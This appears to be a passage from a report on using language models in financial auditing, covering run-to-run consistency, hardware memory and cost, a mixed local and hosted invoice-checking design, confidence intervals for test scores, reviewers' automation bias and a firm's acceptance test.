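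Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models are the right choice for regulated financial work and that very large models are inconsistent because of their architecture. Their evidence is weak. Only one model scored 12.5% for consistency, and Thinking Machines Lab made a model almost twice as large give identical answers on every run by changing the software that ran it. The results also do not favour local deployment, because the hosted Granite model was as consistent as the local Qwen model. Both authors work for IBM, which makes Granite.

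Sixteen runs is also a small sample. Even with a perfect score, the study's 95% confidence interval for the true consistency rate extends down to about 81%. A firm that needs near-perfect repeatability would have to run its own test hundreds of times.

### Repeatable answers that are wrong

Khatchadourian and Franco say they measured "repeatability, not correctness". If a local model always reads the order total on one supplier's invoices instead of the amount billed, running it twice will not reveal the mistake. But a consistent error is easier to reproduce and fix once someone finds it.

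In *Replayable Financial Agents*, the small Granite 3.3 model gave the same decision in all eight attempts at each of 50 cases about suspicious transactions. However, it used no tools, so it never looked up a customer or checked a sanctions list. The test software also recorded "investigate" whenever it could not find a decision in the model's answer, which could make a model look more consistent than it was.

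An agent can also reach the same decision in different ways. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran two hosted models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times on each of 100 invented cases. On average, 94% to 95% of the attempts at a case gave the most common decision, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common path, meaning the same tools, inputs and results. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same tools in the same order and reached the same decision each time, but in one attempt it worded a search differently and missed a record of 50 earlier cases that the other two attempts found. An auditor who reviewed only the decision would not know that one attempt relied on less evidence.

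Two small local models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, repeated every step exactly across eight attempts in nearly all of another 50 cases. But their task always required the same four steps, while the hosted models could choose which tools to use. The comparison is therefore better evidence about fixed procedures than about local models, and a firm could give a hosted model a fixed procedure too.

Repeatable output is useful for testing because the firm can change one prompt and know that any difference in the output came from that change. Auditing standards do not require repeatable output.

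### How much memory a local model needs

The memory for a model's parameters is simple to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 744 billion, such as GLM-5.2 | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, stores about 0.13 MB per token at 16 bits. If Marlow's 90-page lease comes to 45,000 tokens, it needs about 6 GB, on top of 16 GB for the parameters. The total of 22 GB only just fits on a graphics card with 24 GB. With 4-bit parameters, the total falls to about 10 GB. Each additional document processed at the same time needs its own working memory.

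An ordinary computer can be enough for short documents. Khatchadourian and Franco list 16 GB of memory and an eight-core processor as the requirements for running their tests locally.

Quantization reduces the number of bits used to store each parameter, which makes the parameter less precise. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Practical methods reduce the rounding error by using a separate scale for each small group of parameters. Storing these scales makes the file slightly larger than the size given in the table.

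The effect of compression on accuracy depends on the model, the method and the task. It is usually small at 8 bits and larger at 4 bits or fewer. A compressed model might still write fluent summaries but misread more digits in a poor scan, so a general test score may not reveal the problem. The firm should test the compressed version it plans to use, because results for the 16-bit version may not apply.

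### The cost of one workpaper and of a million documents

In FinancialAuditBench, an attempt at a workpaper cost $3.30 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.14 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model. The $3.16 difference equals about two minutes of staff time at $100 an hour. The $0.14 is the price of a hosted service, so it does not show what running the model locally would cost.

Opus would cost $316 more than DeepSeek for 100 workpapers. At the benchmark's pass rates, about 69 of the Opus workpapers would pass every check, compared with 33 for DeepSeek. Each additional workpaper that passes would cost less than $9, which is a bargain if correcting a failed one takes an auditor even ten minutes. Price is therefore a poor reason to choose a weaker model for whole workpapers.

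Reading individual documents is different, because a firm with 50 clients the size of Marlow, each with 20,000 sales invoices, would have a million invoices to read. Suppose a frontier model costs 5 cents per invoice, a cheap hosted model costs 0.21 cents (roughly the same ratio as for the workpapers), and a local system costs $15,000 a year for hardware, electricity and maintenance.

| | Cost of a million invoices | Cost of 20,000 invoices |
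|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Cheap hosted model | $2,100 | $42 |
| Local system | $15,000 | $15,000 |

At a million invoices, the price per item matters most. The two hosted models differ by $47,900, or 479 hours of staff time. The local system becomes cheaper than the frontier model at 300,000 invoices a year, but cheaper than the cheap hosted model only at about seven million. Few firms would save money by running a model locally if a cheap hosted model is good enough and the client allows its use.

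The local system could probably handle the volume. At the speed in Thinking Machines Lab's test, one graphics processor would produce a million short answers in about seven hours, or 12 with the software that makes outputs repeatable. Invoices may be longer than the prompts in that test, but even at a tenth of the speed, the work would take three to five days.

These figures leave out the cost of checking. If a person needs two minutes to check each invoice the model cannot match, every additional 1% of invoices left unmatched adds 10,000 checks and about $33,000. The frontier model would make up for its higher price if it reduced the share of invoices people had to check by about 1.5 percentage points compared with the cheap model.

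### A mixed design and the path of client data

A firm can avoid much of this trade-off by using a stronger model only for the hard cases. Marlow's auditors could process its 20,000 sales invoices like this:

1. A local model reads each invoice and extracts the customer, date and amount, without seeing the ledger.
2. Ordinary code recalculates the invoice total and compares the extracted details with the ledger.
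3. If anything is missing or does not match, the code sends the invoice to a stronger model for a second reading and then repeats the comparison.
4. An auditor investigates the invoices that still do not match and checks a random sample of the matches.

Suppose 1,200 invoices fail the first comparison and a second reading by the stronger model resolves 900 of them. At 5 cents per invoice, the second reading costs $60, compared with $1,000 for sending all 20,000 invoices to the stronger model. An auditor then checks the remaining 300, plus 300 of the matches, which takes about 20 hours at two minutes each and costs $2,000.

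| Step | Client data | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | All 20,000 invoices | The firm's server |
| Comparison | The extracted details and the sales ledger | The firm's server |
| Second reading | 1,200 invoices | The hosted provider, or a larger model on the firm's hardware |
| Human review | 600 invoices and their supporting documents | The firm's audit files |

In this example, 94% of the invoices and the whole ledger stay inside the firm. But the other 6% may be the most sensitive, because they include disputed sales and possible fraud. The provider could also infer from the selection which transactions the auditors are questioning.

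The firm could remove names before sending an invoice out. The Tax Adviser's *Tax ethics and use of generative AI systems* describes hosted tax tools whose users enter only redacted facts. However, Huang and colleagues note that people can sometimes infer sensitive information from what remains. An auditor may also need the customer's name to complete the test. If the contract or Marlow's consent does not cover the second reading, the invoice should go to a large open-weight model on the firm's own servers or straight to a person.

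It makes sense to let code pick out the hard cases, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong reading. *DFAH-Bench* gives this some support. In a simulated bank, an agent completed more tasks when simple structural checks controlled its actions than when either of two model-based systems controlled them, although missing results make the comparison uncertain.

The certification tests the FRC describes should cover the whole chain, including errors the comparison cannot catch. Testers could include invoices whose order total matches the ledger but whose billed amount does not, and count how many reach an auditor.

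## How much reliance a test score can justify

An audit firm that sets up a chain like this has to decide how low the chain's error rate must be and how large a test it needs to show that the rate is that low. Public benchmarks can help the firm choose which models to try first, but each benchmark resembles only part of an audit.

| Test | The model receives | It must produce | Must it search? | Planted errors? | Grading | Closest audit procedure |
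|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | One page with a table | A calculation | No | No | Final number matches | Recalculation |
| TAT-QA | A table and its notes | A number with its scale, or a text answer | No | No | Exact or partial match | Recalculation |
| FinanceBench | A question, with or without the right page | An answer | In the harder versions | No | People in 2023, often a language model since | Inspecting a document |
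| FinAuditing | Part of a tagged filing | The wrong tag, relationship or figure | Within a long text | No, the errors are real | Match with known errors | Checking that totals agree |
| FinVerBench | Three simplified statements | A verdict and the location of any error | No | Yes, in some | Match with the altered figure | Agreeing the statements with each other |
| FinancialAuditBench | About 179 files and a workpaper | A completed or corrected workpaper | Yes | No, but review tasks contain a model's mistakes | About ten checks, all of which must pass | Vouching and other tests of details |

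Skills in arithmetic and handling units carry over best from one test to another. A model that often gets these wrong on FinQA will get them wrong in a workpaper too, so a low score is a good reason to reject it, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model is reliable. Huang and colleagues note that language models had already done well on questions from the exam for certified public accountants, yet the best model in FinancialAuditBench failed at least one check in 31% of its attempts.

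Harder documents can also lower a score on the same kind of task. Panda cites a test in which the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, fell from 82.4% to 48.6% on complex financial spreadsheets. FinQA, TAT-QA and FinanceBench treat the company's figures as correct, so their scores don't measure how well a model judges evidence.

### The range around a score

Suppose a firm tests an invoice-reading tool on 150 invoices and it reads 143 correctly, or 95.3%. Another 150 invoices would probably give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true accuracy rates that fit the result. One common version, the Wilson interval, is

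(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the score, *n* is the number of items and *z* is 1.96. Here it runs from about 91% to 98%. A tool at the bottom of that range makes four times as many errors as one at the top. Panda uses this formula because the simpler textbook one breaks down near 0% and 100%. After a perfect score, for example, the simpler formula gives a range with no width at all.

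A tool that scores perfectly on 150 invoices may still make errors. If its true error rate were 2%, it would pass the test without a mistake about 5% of the time (0.98^150). The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 2%. For any test without errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of items tested.

To support a claim that the error rate is below 0.5%, the firm needs to test 598 invoices and find no errors, because 0.995^598 is just under 5%. It can allow a few errors if it tests more invoices, but it has to choose the limit in advance.

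| Errors allowed | Invoices needed | Chance that a tool with a true error rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 76% |
| 3 | About 1,550 | 93% |

The smallest test is a poor bargain. A tool five times better than the firm requires would fail it almost half the time.

### Why the test documents must resemble the firm's clients' documents

These formulas assume that the test invoices are a random sample of the ones the tool will read. Suppose the tool misreads 0.2% of typed invoices and 5% of poor scans. If scans make up a tenth of the test, the measured error rate will be about 0.7%. At a client where scans make up 60% of the invoices, the rate will be about 3.1%. Testing more invoices with the original mix would make the 0.7% estimate more precise but would not reveal the client's higher rate.

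The invoices also need to come from many suppliers. A tool that misreads one invoice from a supplier will often misread the others, so they add less information than their number suggests. If a test has *m* invoices from each supplier and *r* is the correlation between errors on the same supplier's invoices, then

effective number of invoices = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If 600 invoices come from 20 suppliers and errors on invoices from the same supplier have a correlation of 0.2, the test is equivalent to only about 88 independent invoices. A perfect score would then support a claim that the error rate is below about 3.4%, but not that it is below 0.5%.

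### Many small errors and one large one

An error rate counts every mistake equally, whatever its size in dollars. Marlow's 20,000 sales invoices average $25,000. If a tool misreads 200 of them by $100 each, its accuracy is 99%, and the errors total at most $20,000, a hundredth of Marlow's $2 million materiality. Another tool misreads a single invoice, missing the decimal point in $25,000.00 and reporting $2.5 million. Its accuracy is 99.995%, but that one error is larger than materiality.

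Large errors are not necessarily easier to catch. Panda's planted errors ranged from 0.5% to 20% of the original figure, but at its tightest setting, the program that checked 15 relationships caught large and small errors at almost the same rate. It caught every mismatch between statements but only 14% of the errors in comparisons with the previous year, because it had few rules for those comparisons.

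A firm could accept a modest error rate on small invoices and have a person read every large one. It should use the ledger amount to decide which invoices are large. If it used the tool's reading instead, nobody would check a $2.5 million invoice that the tool misread as $25,000.

### Errors left after review

A reviewer removes some errors and can also add new ones by changing correct results. If *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *d* the share of correct results the reviewer spoils, then

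error rate after review = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *d*

If 5% of results are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 80% of the errors and makes no new ones reduces the error rate to 1%. At Marlow, that means 200 wrong invoices instead of 1,000. If the reviewer also makes 1% of the correct results wrong, that adds 190 errors and nearly doubles the total. If the reviewer opens only one invoice in ten, the 80% applies only to those, so about 920 of the original errors remain.

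Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers labelled each figure as coming from an AI, but had written the wrong ones themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. After three opening items, each person checked seven figures, four of which were wrong.

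| Error in the figure | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

If half of the tool's 1,000 errors at Marlow were wrong digits and half broke a rule, such as counting a deposit as a sale, these catch rates would leave about 435 errors, or 2.2% of the invoices. The reviewer who catches 80% of errors would have left 200. Review similarly leaves more errors whenever the reviewer tends to miss the same kinds of errors that the tool makes.

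Workers corrected fewer figures when they had to type in the right value, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of them did not improve accuracy. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. Seeing three wrong figures at the start did not make workers noticeably more careful later, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour. The workers had only brief training and little at stake, so auditors might do much better on the accounting rules.

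### Experiments with professionals

Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

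The effect was smaller when experts made their own estimate first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's answer. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not make the experts give in to wrong suggestions more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it is not directly comparable with the radiologists' results. The experiment still somewhat supports the FRC's advice that reviewers form their own view before they read the output.

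People can be less likely to correct an error simply because they think an AI made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed either to a person or to an AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part, and they were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they thought it came from an AI.

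People also check a result less carefully when they expected it. Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave applicants for research jobs a coding task in which the same simple mistake produced either an expected or a surprising result. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to find the mistake when the result was surprising. An auditor expects most invoices to agree with the ledger, so a false match is likely to get little attention.

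*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the studies that found it used online workers. The effect was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, though the mammography results are a clear exception. None of these experiments tested auditors, but Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, have proposed two that would.

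Experiments on auditors reviewing other people's work suggest that a catch rate of 80% is optimistic. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, report that reviewers in earlier studies rarely found more than half of the planted errors, even in highly simplified workpapers. Industry specialists found 75% of the errors common in their industry. Senior auditors were better than managers at finding wrong calculations and copying mistakes, while managers were better at finding misapplied or misread tests. At a 50% catch rate, review would reduce the tool's 5% error rate only to 2.5%.

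Reviewers may not realise how much they miss, since *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found them overconfident in their judgements about errors. Carrasco (2016) found that junior auditors who had first prepared basic audit work spotted more mechanical errors when they reviewed workpapers. If models take over that preparation, firms may have to find another way for juniors to learn to recognise errors.

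### How often human auditors fall short

Human auditors make mistakes too, and the most visible evidence comes from inspections. The PCAOB reports a "Part I.A" deficiency when it believes a firm lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives the combined rate for the four largest US firms as 26% of inspected audits in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The 2025 rates for the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34% and 33%. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB put the rate at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

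The FRC inspected 116 UK audits, and 79% needed no more than limited improvements, according to CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026). At the largest firms, the FRC keeps finding problems in areas that require significant judgement, including revenue, provisions and inventory.

These figures are not human error rates comparable to a benchmark score. A deficiency means that the auditors did too little to support their opinion, and the PCAOB (2026) warns in its report on KPMG that the accounts are not necessarily misstated. In that report, eight of 64 audits were deficient. If the 64 were a random sample, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 7% to 23%, but inspectors choose many audits because they look risky.

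The recent fall may also reflect changes at the regulator. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) gives odds of 1 in 14,000 that chance explains the four firms' improvement from 2024 to 2025. The writer suspects that inspections became more lenient after the SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

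Nobody knows how many errors auditors miss. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* points out that most studies count only the errors auditors found and assume that the undetected ones are few or similar to those found.

A fair comparison would give auditors and the tool the same files, instructions and access to the client. Graders would apply the same checks without knowing who did the work, and would measure missed errors and false alarms in dollars. Both sides' work should be reviewed, because a firm would not normally rely on a junior's unreviewed work either. Auditors should be able to consult colleagues, which the accountants in Barton's bookkeeping test could not do.

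### A firm's own acceptance test

A firm can run an acceptance test as part of its certification process. For a tool that reads sales invoices and compares them with the ledger, the test could work like this:

1. **Define the use and the limits.** The firm specifies the documents, languages and types of client. Before seeing any results, it sets the highest acceptable error rate after review and the largest acceptable error in dollars.
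2. **Draw the sample.** It takes invoices at random from many past clients and suppliers, where its contracts allow. For a limit of 0.5% before review, it might use about 1,550 and allow three errors. It keeps these separate from the documents used to develop the prompts.
3. **Establish the right answers.** Two auditors read each invoice independently and a third settles any disagreement. Their individual mistakes give the firm a human error rate for the same task.
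4. **Add a separate set of difficult cases.** The errors that Huang and colleagues found in agents' work are a good source. The firm can remove a shipping record, put a needed detail only in the full log, or make a client's cash report disagree with the bank statement. Someone must confirm that each planted error is visible to the tool. Panda had to exclude 119 altered statements because the changed figure did not appear in them.
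5. **Run the version that staff will use.** The firm tests the whole set-up, including the document scanner, and repeats the test to see whether the errors change from run to run.
6. **Count the errors by type and size.** The firm records wrong readings, false matches, false alarms and missing answers separately, then calculates the upper limit of the error rate. It also looks at scans, foreign languages and large invoices on their own, because a good average can hide a bad result in one group.
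7. **Test the reviewers.** Staff who will review the tool's output receive a normal batch containing planted errors, under normal time pressure. If they catch 80 of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. With a 5% tool error rate, that would leave errors in 0.7% to 1.4% of invoices, plus any that the reviewers introduce.
8. **Decide where auditors may use the tool.** If it passes on typed invoices and fails on scans, the firm approves it only for typed ones and sends the scans to a person. It then keeps checking the tool on invoices with known answers.
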